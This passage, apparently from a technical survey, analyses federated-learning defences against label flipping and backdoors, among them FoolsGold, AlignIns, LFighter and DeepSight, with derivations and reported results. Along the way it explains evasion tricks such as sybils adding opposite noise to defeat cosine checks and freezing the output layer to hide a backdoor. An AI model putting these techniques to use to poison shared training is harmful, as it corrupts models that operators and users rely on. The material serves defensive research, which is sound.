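Pardoning protects an honest client that happens to resemble the attackers, such as the client that really has the ones. Suppose its similarity to a sybil is 0.6, while the sybils' similarity to each other is 0.95. Step 4 reduces the 0.6 to 0.38 and leaves the 0.95 unchanged. With $\kappa=1$ and no rescaling in step 5, a client gets full weight if its highest similarity is below about 0.38 and no weight if it is above about 0.62.

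The hard cutoff matters when there are many sybils, because a thousand clients with a weight of 0.01 together have as much influence as ten with full weight. In one test with 990 sybils and 10 honest clients, FoolsGold stopped the attack, but a version without step 6 did not.

Summing each client's updates over many rounds into a history reduces the relative effect of noise. Suppose each client in the million-coordinate example repeats its vectors every round with fresh noise. The vectors in its history then grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, while the noise grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The similarity between two attackers' histories is $T/(T+12.5)$, which rises from 0.07 after one round, far too low for FoolsGold to act on, to more than 0.62 after 21 rounds.

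However, the honest clients in that example also share a vector, so their similarity rises as $T/(T+25)$. After 100 rounds it is 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the attackers. Step 5 rescales every client's weight, so the honest clients get full weight and the attackers still get about 0.72. If the honest clients had no shared vector, the attackers' weight would have been zero from round 21 onward. FoolsGold therefore depends on honest clients differing from each other as well as on attackers being alike.

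### How FoolsGold performed

The original experiments mostly used small models and favourable data. The digit classifier has a single layer with 7,840 weights, and in most tests each class belonged to exactly one honest client. Fung and colleagues also varied how much data clients had in common, from none to fully IID, for both honest clients and sybils. With five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack never succeeded on more than 1% of its target images in either the digit or the face tests. Most of these tests used neither histories nor feature weights.

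The defence was weaker on Amazon product reviews, each represented by 10,000 word features. When clients trained on one review at a time, the attack rate was 4.76%. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, but the explanation is probably simpler. An update from a single review changes only the weights for words in that review, so two sybils' updates hardly overlap.

Comparing clients' updates by cosine distance can miss a single attacker, because no other client sends similar updates. When one client planted a backdoor that turned marked digits into sevens, the backdoor failed, but FoolsGold penalised honest clients and overall accuracy fell below 80%. Adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time.

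Sybils can also make themselves look different. Let two of them compute the same malicious update $a$, choose a noise vector $\zeta$ of the same length at right angles to it, and send $a+\zeta$ and $a-\zeta$. The sum is still $2a$, but the cosine is zero, since

$$(a+\zeta)\cdot(a-\zeta)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert\zeta\rVert^2=0$$

This trick beat FoolsGold on digit images when FoolsGold compared all weights, because the images' black borders give the attacker many useless weights to put noise in. The trick failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% of weights. At 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell.

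Later tests on harder data are much less favourable. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested FoolsGold on IID CIFAR-10 images with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. When each attacker put a simple pixel backdoor in half of its data, backdoor accuracy was 68.8% with FoolsGold and 67.6% with no defence. But against Neurotoxin, FoolsGold reduced backdoor accuracy from 79.4% to 2.8%. Neurotoxin confines each malicious update to parameters that the previous round's average barely changed, which makes the malicious updates more alike.

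With 100 clients and a random 20 in each round, the pixel backdoor reached 99.99% under FoolsGold on both IID and non-IID data. This may differ from the original results because of the type of attack. A client that relabels all its examples of one class changes the output layer in a specific way, whereas a client that puts a backdoor in half its images still trains on the same task as the other clients with the other half.

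*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons FoolsGold makes grows with the square of the number of clients, and that its histories take memory. Storing 80 megabytes of history for each of 80,000 phones would take 6.4 terabytes, although a server that stores only output layers would need far less. To keep these histories, the server must also recognise each client from one round to the next, which conflicts with anonymous participation.

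### Length and location

Cosine distance ignores the length of an update, which can be evidence of an attack. In the million-coordinate example, length alone separated the attackers from honest clients by about 27 standard deviations until the attackers shrank their updates by 2%. Cosine distance also can't detect that an update has been scaled up, so FLAME clips updates after filtering them.

Length is still a poor main criterion. The lengths of honest updates vary with each client's learning rate and other training settings, and attackers can match them. In the PGD attack, for example, a malicious client repeatedly pulls its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model while it trains. Xu and colleagues found that Multi-Krum failed against this attack once more than 20% of clients were malicious. They also argue that length becomes less useful as training converges, because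 all updates get shorter. That is a good objection to a fixed limit on length, but not to comparing lengths within one round, since honest and malicious updates can shrink together.

Like Euclidean distance, cosine distance does not show where in the model two clients' updates differ. If the server shuffled the coordinates of all updates in the same way, mixing early layers with the output layer, every cosine would stay the same.

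Cosine distance can stay small even when an attacker changes many coordinates. If an attacker reverses the sign of coordinates that hold a fraction $q$ of an update's squared length, the cosine between the original and altered updates is $1-2q$. In an update with normally distributed values, the smallest 30% of coordinates by magnitude hold only about 1.5% of the squared length, so reversing all of them leaves the cosine at about 0.97.

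### Adding the signs of important parameters

AlignIns, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, combines a cosine with a count of signs. It computes two numbers for each client.

The first measure is the cosine between the client's update and the current global model. Comparing each client with one fixed vector takes less computation than comparing all pairs of clients. The reasoning is that training on a backdoor as well as the main task turns an update away from the honest direction. But the cosine can miss a great deal, because a malicious shift at right angles to the global model changes the cosine only by making the update longer.

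For the second number, the server finds the majority sign of each coordinate across all clients. It then takes the 30% of coordinates where the client's own update is largest in absolute value and computes the share whose sign matches the majority. For example, if an update has ten coordinates, its three largest are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.6, and the majority sign is positive for all three, the share is 2/3. The server checks the largest coordinates because an attacker who concentrates on parameters that other clients rarely change will have its largest values there.

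The server then rejects any client for which either number is more than one standard deviation from the median of all clients. A client can therefore be rejected for unusually high agreement as well as unusually low agreement. Finally, the server clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

On CIFAR-10, across three attacks at two poisoned-data rates each, AlignIns reduced average backdoor accuracy from 61.7% to 2.2% with IID data and from 53.6% to 1.8% with non-IID data. An ideal filter that removed exactly the malicious clients reduced it to 2.1% and 1.8%. With 100 clients and random selection, where FoolsGold failed, AlignIns kept the pixel backdoor's accuracy to 0.9% with IID data and 1.9% with non-IID data. In a test on non-IID data with 20% of clients making an untargeted attack, accuracy was 85.0% with AlignIns and 13.0% with plain averaging.

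Xu and colleagues also tested the parts separately against the pixel backdoor. Without any defence, backdoor accuracy was 67.6% with IID data and 86.3% with non-IID data.

| Parts of AlignIns in use | Backdoor accuracy, IID | Backdoor accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the global model | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Signs of the largest 30% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, followed by clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

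With IID data, either of AlignIns's two directional measures is enough to stop the backdoor. With non-IID data, the backdoor still works almost half the time when both are used, and adding clipping lowers that to 1.7%. Clipping happens after filtering, so it cannot change which clients the server rejects in that round. It limits the effect of attackers who get through, and may keep the model cleaner for later rounds. Much of AlignIns's success on non-IID data therefore depends on update length, which the two measures don't capture.

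The evidence only partly supports using the largest 30% of coordinates. Using the largest 50% raised non-IID backdoor accuracy from 47.0% to 77.9%, as one would expect if small coordinates add noise, but using 70% raised it only to 61.8%. The rejection thresholds matter more. On non-IID CIFAR-10, raising both thresholds from 1 to 2 increased backdoor accuracy under the PGD attack from 2.3% to 81.3%, and lowering only the cosine threshold to 0.5 increased it to 63.6%. On CIFAR-100, the thresholds made little difference.

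A threshold of one standard deviation can also reject many honest clients. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, fewer than half of all clients pass both checks in a round without attackers. Xu and colleagues report accuracies but no rejection rates. With no attack, AlignIns lowered main-task accuracy by 0.8 points on IID CIFAR-10 and by 4.2 points on non-IID CIFAR-100.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) revises this design in a defence called FedDAB. FedDAB adds each client's signs from earlier rounds to the sign check and changes the clients' training so that honest updates agree more in direction and length. It uses each client's average cosine with all other clients instead of its cosine with the global model.

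That average depends on the number of attackers. In the million-coordinate example with 100 clients, a lone attacker averages 0.0377 and an honest client 0.0385. Averaging reduces the noise to about 0.0002, so the attacker's average is lower by around three standard deviations, and it stands out as too different. With twenty attackers, the attackers average 0.0447 and honest clients 0.0383, so the attackers stand out as too similar. With three attackers, their similarity to each other almost exactly offsets their difference from honest clients, so the average can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

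## Why does the output layer show that a client trained on false labels?

Comparing whole updates ignores information available to the server about where an attack acts. Much of this information is available for false labels, because a classifier's output layer has one neuron for each label and a false label reverses the training signal at exactly two of them.

### The gradient at an output neuron

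The layer before the output layer passes on a vector of activations, $h$, which describes the image. Output neuron $c$ has weights $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, and computes the score $o_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class $y$:

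$$L=-\log p_y=-o_y+\log\sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c$. The term $-o_y$ contributes −1 if $c$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. If $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}=p_c-y_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,h$$

For an image of the source class, the global model might assign a probability of 0.8 to the source class, 0.05 to the target class, and a total of 0.15 to the other eight classes.

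| Label on the image | Source bias gradient | Target bias gradient | Other eight, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Flipped to the target | +0.8 | −0.95 | +0.15 |

Training moves each parameter against its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.01, training on the true label raises the source bias by 0.002, while training on the flipped label lowers it by 0.008 and raises the target bias by 0.0095. The two neurons' weights move along $h$ in the same proportions as their biases.

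Flipping the label changes $y$ but not $p$, so it always adds exactly 1 to the source gradient and subtracts 1 from the target gradient. In this first step, it doesn't affect the other eight neurons.

### Why the contrast grows, and what blurs it

Since flipping always shifts the gradients by the same amount, the contrast grows only because honest gradients shrink as the global model improves.

| Global model's $p_{\text{source}}$, $p_{\text{target}}$ | Honest gradients (source, target) | Flipped gradients (source, target) | Flipped length ÷ honest length |
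|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 (untrained) | −0.9, +0.1 | +0.1, −0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.05 | −0.2, +0.05 | +0.8, −0.95 | 6 |
| 0.98, 0.005 | −0.02, +0.005 | +0.98, −0.995 | 68 |

A successful attack keeps the model from reaching the last row, but honest and flipped gradients still differ. If the model ends up giving both classes a probability of 0.5, the two gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used the same derivation and expected errors for the source and target classes to stay large, while errors for the other classes fade because honest and malicious clients agree about them. They measured gradient lengths throughout training with 10% and 30% of clients malicious, and the source and target neurons always had larger gradients than the other output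 neurons.

However, the server receives the sum of many local steps rather than the gradient of one image at the global model. In their CIFAR-10 tests, each of 20 clients went through its 2,500 images three times in batches of 32, which is about 235 steps. The malicious client's model learns the false label during these steps. Once that model gives a source image a target probability of 0.9, the image contributes only −0.1 to the target gradient, compared with −0.95 at the start. Later steps therefore add little evidence of the attack, but they still add noise from the client's other images. The earlier layers also change during training, so $h$ changes too.

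Measuring early can limit the blurring. *DeMAC*, by Yang, Gu and He, scores each client by the length of its output-layer gradient after the first local pass through the data, and treats unusually high scores as suspicious. The score rises with the poisoned-data rate. But a server that gets only the finished update can't compute this score, and a client that controls its own training could misreport it. DeMAC also waits to start detecting until the global model's accuracy on a validation set has settled, so the server needs some data of its own. An honest client can also score high if the global model classifies its images badly, because its errors $p_c-y_c$ are then large too.

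### How much of the update the attack changes

Jebreel and colleagues tested the effect directly by training one CIFAR-10 client twice, once with correct labels and once with its cat images labelled as dogs, and measuring the angle between the two results.

| Part of the update | Angle between honest and poisoned versions |
|---|---|
| Whole update | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 69° |
| Source and target neurons only | 115° |
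| Other output neurons | 18° |

The whole gradients had lengths of about 351,000, while the output layer's were only 73 and 100. At a length of 351,000, an angle of 0.41° corresponds to a difference of roughly 2,500, and the output layer accounts for only about 100 of it. So most of the difference between the two runs is outside the output layer, although some of it may come from the random order of training batches. The output layer is useful because its own gradient is short, so the attack changes its direction by a large angle.

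This experiment compares a client with itself, so it doesn't measure how much honest clients differ. To compare clients with each other, Jebreel and colleagues plotted all 20, 6 of them malicious. With IID data, the two groups were mixed together in the plot of whole updates but clearly separated in the plot of the output layer. With non-IID data, the output layer no longer separated them clearly, but the source and target neurons still did.

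### Looking at one suspected class

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of examining single output neurons to detect label flipping. FoolsGold had already compared whole output layers in 2018, and a still earlier defence, Auror, had found that all its most informative features came from the final layer.

Tolpegin and colleagues' method starts from a class that the server suspects is under attack:

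1. From each client's update, keep only the parameters of the suspected source class's output neuron.
2. Collect these vectors over many rounds, and rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Reduce them to two numbers each with principal component analysis, and plot them.

If the server doesn't know which class to suspect, it repeats this for every class. It doesn't need to guess the target.

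The tests used IID data from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Five of the 50 clients took part in each round, and between 2% and 20% of the 50 were malicious. In every plot the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only one client was malicious. That client would have taken part in about 19 of the 190 rounds in the plot.

This is evidence that the neuron contains a signal, but it doesn't test a filter. The algorithm ends by drawing a plot, so somebody has to decide which cluster to reject, and the paper gives no detection or false positive rates. Pooling many rounds also means the server identifies attackers late. Tolpegin and colleagues argue that late identification is good enough, because models poisoned only in the first 75 rounds recovered once the attack stopped.

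Their attack results give a reason to examine each class separately. With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the model recognised no images from the source class, yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

### Comparing angles, then clustering two neurons

FL-Defender (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) represents each client by how similar its whole output layer is to those of the other clients. It doesn't require a guess about the source class.

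1. Compute the cosine similarity between the output-layer gradients of every pair of clients, so that each client has a row of similarities.
2. Reduce each row to two numbers with principal component analysis.
3. Take the median of each number over all clients as the centre.
4. Compute the cosine between each client's pair of numbers and the centre, and add it to the client's running total from earlier rounds.
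5. Subtract the first quartile of all totals, set negative results to zero, and use what remains to weight the clients' updates.

Step 5 gives no weight to roughly a quarter of clients (about 5 of 20), whether or not anyone is attacking. The design assumes that at most 20% of clients are malicious, so this quarter can include all of them, but it will normally include honest clients too.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of which were malicious and labelled dogs as cats. The attack success rate is the share of dogs that the model classifies as cats. Under plain averaging, it is 15% to 16% even without an attack, because the model confuses the two animals.

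| Defence | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 33.6% | 29.6% |
| Multi-Krum (whole updates) | 37.7% | 51.5% |
| FoolsGold | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| FL-Defender | 15.0% | 16.6% |

Multi-Krum gave worse results than no defence, whereas FL-Defender returned the error to about its normal level on both kinds of data. On film reviews with two labels, FoolsGold and FL-Defender both scored 13.6%, against 54.0% with no defence. With two labels, every output neuron is either the source or the target, so there are no irrelevant neurons to remove.

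LFighter removes them when there are more labels. Jebreel and colleagues described it in their 2022 paper and published it under this name in 2024, in *LFighter*. For IID or moderately non-IID data, it works as follows:

1. For each output neuron, add up the lengths of all clients' gradients. The two neurons with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
2. Keep only the gradients of those two neurons, and split the clients into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two cluster centres.
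3. For each client, find the largest angle to any other member of its cluster, and average these angles over the cluster. A low average means a tight cluster.
4. Multiply the average by the cluster's share of all clients, and reject the cluster with the lower score.

A cluster scores lower if it has fewer members or if its members are more similar, both of which are treated as signs of an attack. Suppose 30 attackers have an average largest angle of 40° and 70 honest clients have an average of 80°. The scores are 12 and 56, so the server rejects the attackers. With 60 attackers and 40 honest clients, the scores would be 24 and 32, and the server would still reject the attackers. The rule can therefore work against a malicious majority if the attackers are similar enough. But k-means always returns two clusters, so the server rejects one even when nobody is attacking. That may do little harm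 with IID data, where the remaining clients can stand in for the rejected ones, but it is riskier when clients' data differ.

Jebreel and colleagues tested label flipping on digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to 50% of clients malicious, and report that LFighter stayed effective throughout. One of their measures was how much the source class's accuracy varied during training, calculated as its standard deviation divided by its mean. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, this was 0.15 with LFighter, 0.28 with plain averaging and 0.45 with Multi-Krum, compared with 0.14 for plain averaging without an attack. At 50% malicious clients, the attack began to have some effect on LFighter, whose figure rose to 0.17 on non-IID data and 0.24 on IID data.

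### The output layer also reflects a client's label mix

An honest client's mix of labels affects the same neurons. Averaged over all of a client's images at the start of local training, the bias gradient of neuron $c$ is

$$\bar p_c-q_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the global model gives class $c$ on those images, and $q_c$ is the share of the client's labels that are $c$. The biases therefore compare the labels that the global model expects with the labels that the client used.

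Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of images from ten classes and labels all its source images as targets. Its labels are 0% source and 20% target. An honest client with no source images and twice the usual number of target images has the same proportions of labels. Whether the server can distinguish the two clients depends on how good the global model is.

| Probability the model gives the correct class | Attacker (source, target) | Honest client (source, target) |
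|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (untrained) | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| 0.8 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.022, −0.022 |
| 0.98 | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.002, −0.002 |

(The model divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.)

In the untrained model, the two clients have identical bias gradients. Once the model is good enough to classify the honest client's target images correctly, the gradients bear little resemblance to each other. The weight gradients distinguish the clients somewhat even earlier because they include the activations $h$. The attacker's update moves the target neuron's weights towards the activations of source images, while the honest client's moves them towards those of real target images. DeepSight uses the output layer's dependence on training labels, through measures called NEUPs and DDifs, to estimate clients' label mixes and group clients by them.

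Jebreel and colleagues examined the extreme case, in which each of 100 clients had images of only one digit. Four of the ten clients with sevens labelled them as ones, and their updates were very close to those of the honest clients with ones. Splitting the clients into two clusters does not work here, because the honest clients already form ten. For such data, LFighter instead takes the two largest neurons of each client separately, clusters the clients with HDBSCAN, and looks for two clusters whose average gradient is largest at the same neuron. It then rejects the smaller of the two, along with any outliers. Jebreel and colleagues report no false positives in this test. The procedure needs fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class, and it would also reject an honest client that is the only one with its label.

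The server must also know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest inspecting a plot of the gradients, asking clients which classes they have, or reading the signs of the bias gradients. Malicious clients can lie about their classes. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the signs. When a client trains on one image, the gradient for the image's own class has the opposite sign to all the others. (The paper's formula gives zero for the other classes' bias gradients, but the correct value is $p_c$.) The signs are less reliable with many images. If 5% of a client's labels are sevens and the global model assigns seven an average probability of 10% on that client's images, the gradient for seven is positive even though the client has sevens.

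A client's mix of labels most affects a filter that uses only biases. *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, 2025) reduces each update from more than 537,000 parameters to the ten biases of the output layer. The server computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness of each client's ten biases and compares them with thresholds taken from all clients in the round. By the formula above, the minimum and maximum mostly show which labels a client has more or fewer of than the global model predicts.

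The filter passes a client only if its maximum is below the median of all clients' maxima, so at least half of the clients fail in every round. On IID CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 91.0% to 8.3%, but also reduced main-task accuracy from 79.5% to 73.7%. On handwritten digits divided by writer, Wilkerson and colleagues found that honest and malicious biases could overlap. The filter still held the backdoor's success rate to 0.84% with 10% of clients malicious, but with 30% the rate was 98.7%. It fell to 1.5% when they added a second rule, which reverses the server's step for any parameter if too few clients agree on its direction. The second rule failed almost completely on its own, so the two seem to depend on each other.

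### Are poisoned updates more alike than honest ones?

After clustering the clients, the server still has to decide which cluster is malicious. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) uses similarity for this, based on the same assumption as FoolsGold that attackers' updates are more alike than honest ones. It reduces each client's output-layer update to two numbers with principal component analysis, splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, and flags the cluster with the higher average cosine similarity. Unlike LFighter, it does not use cluster size to decide.

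STAR-FL also compares each client's update with a running average of that client's earlier updates, and it reverses the server's step for parameters on which the remaining clients disagree. With 30% of clients planting a backdoor, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.1% to 72.6%.

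It is hard to say how much of this comes from the output layer. Tabassum and Wu tested the parts separately with only 10% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time with filtering by output-layer similarity and 4.7% with reversing steps but no filtering. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 2.0% with the filter and 1.3% with reversing steps. These tests also provide little evidence about similarity between attackers. Only 2 of the 20 clients were malicious, and each round used a random 10, so only about 24% of rounds had two poisoned updates to compare.

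The assumption weakens with non-IID data because the attackers' own data then also differ. On Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, attack success was 9.1% at a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 and 20.1% at 0.5. For these tests, Tabassum and Wu also let the number of clusters vary instead of fixing it at two.

It can also fail for the opposite reason, when honest clients' output layers are too alike. On IID digit images, Jebreel and colleagues found that the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against FoolsGold, which penalised honest clients for their similarity and let some of the attackers through. FoolsGold generally worked on IID CIFAR-10, where images vary more.

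*FedGrad* observes that honest updates are diverse in the first rounds and become more similar as the global model converges. The method therefore uses one filter from the start and adds another after a set number of rounds. It represents each client by the sum of the weight gradients at each output neuron, together with the biases. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method detects almost all malicious clients and keeps backdoor accuracy below 8%.

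### Attacks that leave little trace

A backdoor weakens the signal because the attacker still labels ordinary source images correctly. In the earlier example, the image had a probability of 0.8 for the source class and 0.05 for the target class. If the global model ignores the trigger, and the attacker puts the trigger and a false label on half of its source images, the average gradients over all of them are +0.3 and −0.45, compared with +0.8 and −0.95 when it flips every label. If it poisons only a tenth, the averages are −0.1 and −0.05, so the source neuron moves in the same direction as an honest client's, but more slowly.

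The network can learn a backdoor by changing its output weights, or by changing earlier layers so that the trigger produces the activations of the target class. In the second case, the output layer already predicts the target class, so $p_c-y_c$ falls to nearly zero and the output layer changes little. An attacker who controls training can encourage this by freezing the output layer while the rest of the model learns the trigger.

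Tabassum and Wu justify their features by saying that backdoor attackers mainly alter the final layer, but Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect backdoors to be harder to see there than label flipping. FL-Defender's results support Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's view. It was tested against a backdoor that used a white square to make the model classify cars as planes. On IID CIFAR-10, it came close to the no-attack result. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it did better than the alternatives but still performed poorly.

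Some attacks on many classes cancel out in the biases. Suppose a client has equal numbers of each digit and swaps the labels of its sevens and ones. Its share of each label stays the same, so its average bias gradients at the start of training do too. The same is true on average if it labels every image at random. A filter that uses only biases would therefore miss a client whose labels are all wrong.

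Random labels are still detectable in the we“ights' gradients. If the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.8, the gradient for that class averages +0.7 times $h$, because a random label is correct only a tenth of the time. A score based on the length of the output-layer gradient should respond strongly to this. LFighter would examine only two of the ten affected neurons, and the attack doesn't single out any pair.

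## How does DeepSight infer a client's training labels?

False labels and honest differences in label mix change the same output neurons, so a filter that looks for false labels has to allow for those differences. DeepSight uses differences in label mix as evidence. Rieger and colleagues reason that a backdoor is usually a narrow task with few labels, whereas ordinary data cover many. In their word-prediction example, an attacker who devotes half of its training data to the backdoor takes half of its labels from five words in a vocabulary of 50,000. A server that can estimate label mixes can look for clients whose labels are this concentrated.

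Using less attack data weakens the backdoor, and an attacker can't make up for this by scaling the update, because DeepSight also clips updates to the median length. The filter therefore mainly needs to catch attackers who train heavily on a narrow task.

Other researchers have estimated label mixes from updates to show that updates leak private information. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) does so from the output layer's weights, using sample data for the different labels. *Fed-Listing* (2026), which deals with graph data, uses last-layer gradients and assumes the server has data similar to the clients'. DeepSight's server has no data, but it only needs to identify which clients have similar label mixes and which mixes are narrow, not the exact proportions.

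### The energy of an output neuron

DeepSight first measures how much each output neuron changed. For one client, let $\Delta b_i$ be the change in the bias of neuron $i$, and $\Delta w_{i,h}$ the change in its weight from neuron $h$ in the layer before. The neuron's update energy is

$$E_i=|\Delta b_i|+\sum_h|\Delta w_{i,h}|$$

Its normalized update energy, or NEUP, is its share of the squared energy over all $P$ labels:

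$$C_i=\frac{E_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{P}E_j^2}$$

A client's NEUPs add up to 1. Squaring exaggerates differences, so a neuron with twice the energy of another has four times its NEUP.

Multiplying an update by any number $\lambda$ other than zero multiplies every energy by $|\lambda|$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{(|\lambda|E_i)^2}{\sum_j(|\lambda|E_j)^2}=\frac{\lambda^2E_i^2}{\lambda^2\sum_jE_j^2}=C_i$$

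Because NEUPs are normalized, they don't change when an attacker multiplies its update by 5. Without normalization, the attacker could also have one client submit an enormous update to make the energies of its other clients look ordinary in comparison.

The same calculation with $\lambda=-1$ shows that an update and its exact reverse have identical NEUPs, so NEUPs can't be used to tell them apart. A client that labels sevens as ones and a client that labels ones as sevens change the same two neurons in opposite directions, so their NEUPs may be almost the same.

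Rieger and colleagues expect frequent labels to have high energies, because each example of a label adjusts that label's neuron most. This is only roughly true, because the output bias of an absent label can move more than that of a label with an ordinary share of the data. For example, if a classifier with ten labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly, and half of a client's images are threes, the average gradient for the output bias of three is −0.044 at the start of training. The average is +0.011 for a label that the client doesn't have and exactly 0 for a label that makes up 10% of its images.

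The weights reduce this problem because images of different classes produce different activations, so their contributions cancel less completely. The weights also dominate the sum. In the word-prediction model, for example, each output neuron has 200 weights and only one bias. A large vocabulary probably also reduces the problem, since the model gives most unused words a probability near zero and the parameters of their neurons barely change.

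*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) also finds that, under federated averaging, the change in a client's output biases depends on both its label mix and the model's errors for each label, which vary during training. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) tries to recover label counts after several passes through the data, so it has to approximate those errors at each intermediate stage. DeepSight doesn't approximate them. This matters less when it compares clients, because two clients with similar data and the same starting model should also have similar errors.

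### Counting the labels that matter

A client's Threshold Exceedings are the number of its NEUPs above a threshold $\xi$, which depends on its largest NEUP:

$$\xi=\max\left(0.01,\frac{1}{P}\right)\max_i C_i$$

A low count means a few labels dominate the update. The server flags a client as suspicious if its count is less than half the median across all clients.

With five labels, the threshold is 20% of the largest NEUP. Here are two clients, one with a dominant label and one without:

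| | One dominant label | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Energies | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| Sum of squared energies | 104 | 75 |
| NEUPs | 0.962 and four of 0.010 | 0.333, 0.213, 0.213, 0.120, 0.120 |
| Threshold | 0.192 | 0.067 |
| Threshold Exceedings | 1 | 5 |

If most clients score 5, the boundary is 2.5 and the server flags the first client. But that client may be honest, since a client whose images nearly all show one class can label them correctly and still have exactly these energies, and therefore a score of 1. The count doesn't indicate whether the labels are correct, or even which label dominates.

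For models with at least 100 labels, the threshold is 1% of the largest NEUP. Because NEUPs use squared energies, this corresponds to 10% of the largest energy. With ten labels, the threshold is about 32% of the largest energy.

Rieger and colleagues varied the 1% figure in a network-intrusion test with 70 honest and 30 malicious clients. Lowering it raised the malicious clients' counts and let more of those clients pass. Raising it produced false positives at first, but above 5% the honest clients' counts fell so far that the boundary dropped too, and the server began to miss attackers.

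The boundary depends on the median, so it adapts to how varied the clients' labels are overall but not to differences between honest clients. If honest counts range from 10 to 100 with a median of 50, the server flags every honest client below 25.

A small difference between the paper's text and its pseudocode matters for models with few labels. The rule in the text flags counts below the boundary, while the pseudocode also flags counts equal to it. A model with two labels can only produce counts of 1 or 2. If the median is 2, the boundary is 1, so the rule in the text cannot flag any client.

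### Testing the models on random inputs

DeepSight's other new feature, the division difference or DDif, compares what the local and global models predict. The server generates 20,000 random inputs $s_m$, runs both models on them and averages the ratio of their outputs for each label $i$:

$$\text{DDif}_i=\frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m=1}^{20{,}000}\frac{f_i(s_m;W)}{f_i(s_m;G)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that a model assigns to label $i$, $W$ is the client's model and $G$ is the global model. A DDif above 1 usually means that local training made the label more likely in general. The server repeats the calculation with three random seeds so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw of inputs.

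It may seem odd that random noise can reveal anything about training data. The simplest case, in which local training changes only the output biases, shows why it can. If the bias for label $i$ changes by $\delta_i$ and the global model gave an input the probabilities $p_j$, the ratio on that input is

$$\frac{f_i(s;W)}{f_i(s;G)}=\frac{e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}$$

The numerator doesn't depend on the input, and the denominator is the same for all labels, so the label whose bias rose most has the highest ratio on every input, even a meaningless one. For example, if the global model gave a label a probability of 0.1, and that label's bias rises by 0.5 while the others stay the same, the ratio is 1.55 for that label and 0.94 for the rest.

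Dividing by the global model's output also removes the global model's bias toward certain labels. The global model might classify almost any noise image as a frog, but if the local model does so equally often, the ratio for frogs stays near 1.

Real training also changes weights and earlier layers, and the effect of those changes depends on the input. In many networks, activations are never negative, so training that moves a neuron's weights towards the activations of real images tends to raise its score on other inputs too. However, noise may not activate the relevant parts of the network.

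*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) partly supports this idea. In federated distillation, clients share their models' outputs on public data instead of their parameters. These outputs reflect the labels in a client's private data even when the public data come from a different distribution. But public data are still real data, so extending this result to noise, as DeepSight does, is a considerable extrapolation.

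Unlike NEUPs, DDifs depend on every layer of the model and keep the direction of a change. But they change when an attacker scales its update. In the example above, doubling the update raises the bias change from 0.5 to 1, and the ratio for that label from 1.55 to 2.32. Rieger and colleagues state in one place that scaling doesn't affect DDifs, but their proofs cover only NEUPs, Threshold Exceedings and cosine distances.

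Very small denominators are another weakness. If the global model gives a label a probability of one in 100 million on one random input and the local model gives it 1%, the ratio is a million, which adds 50 to the average over all 20,000 inputs.

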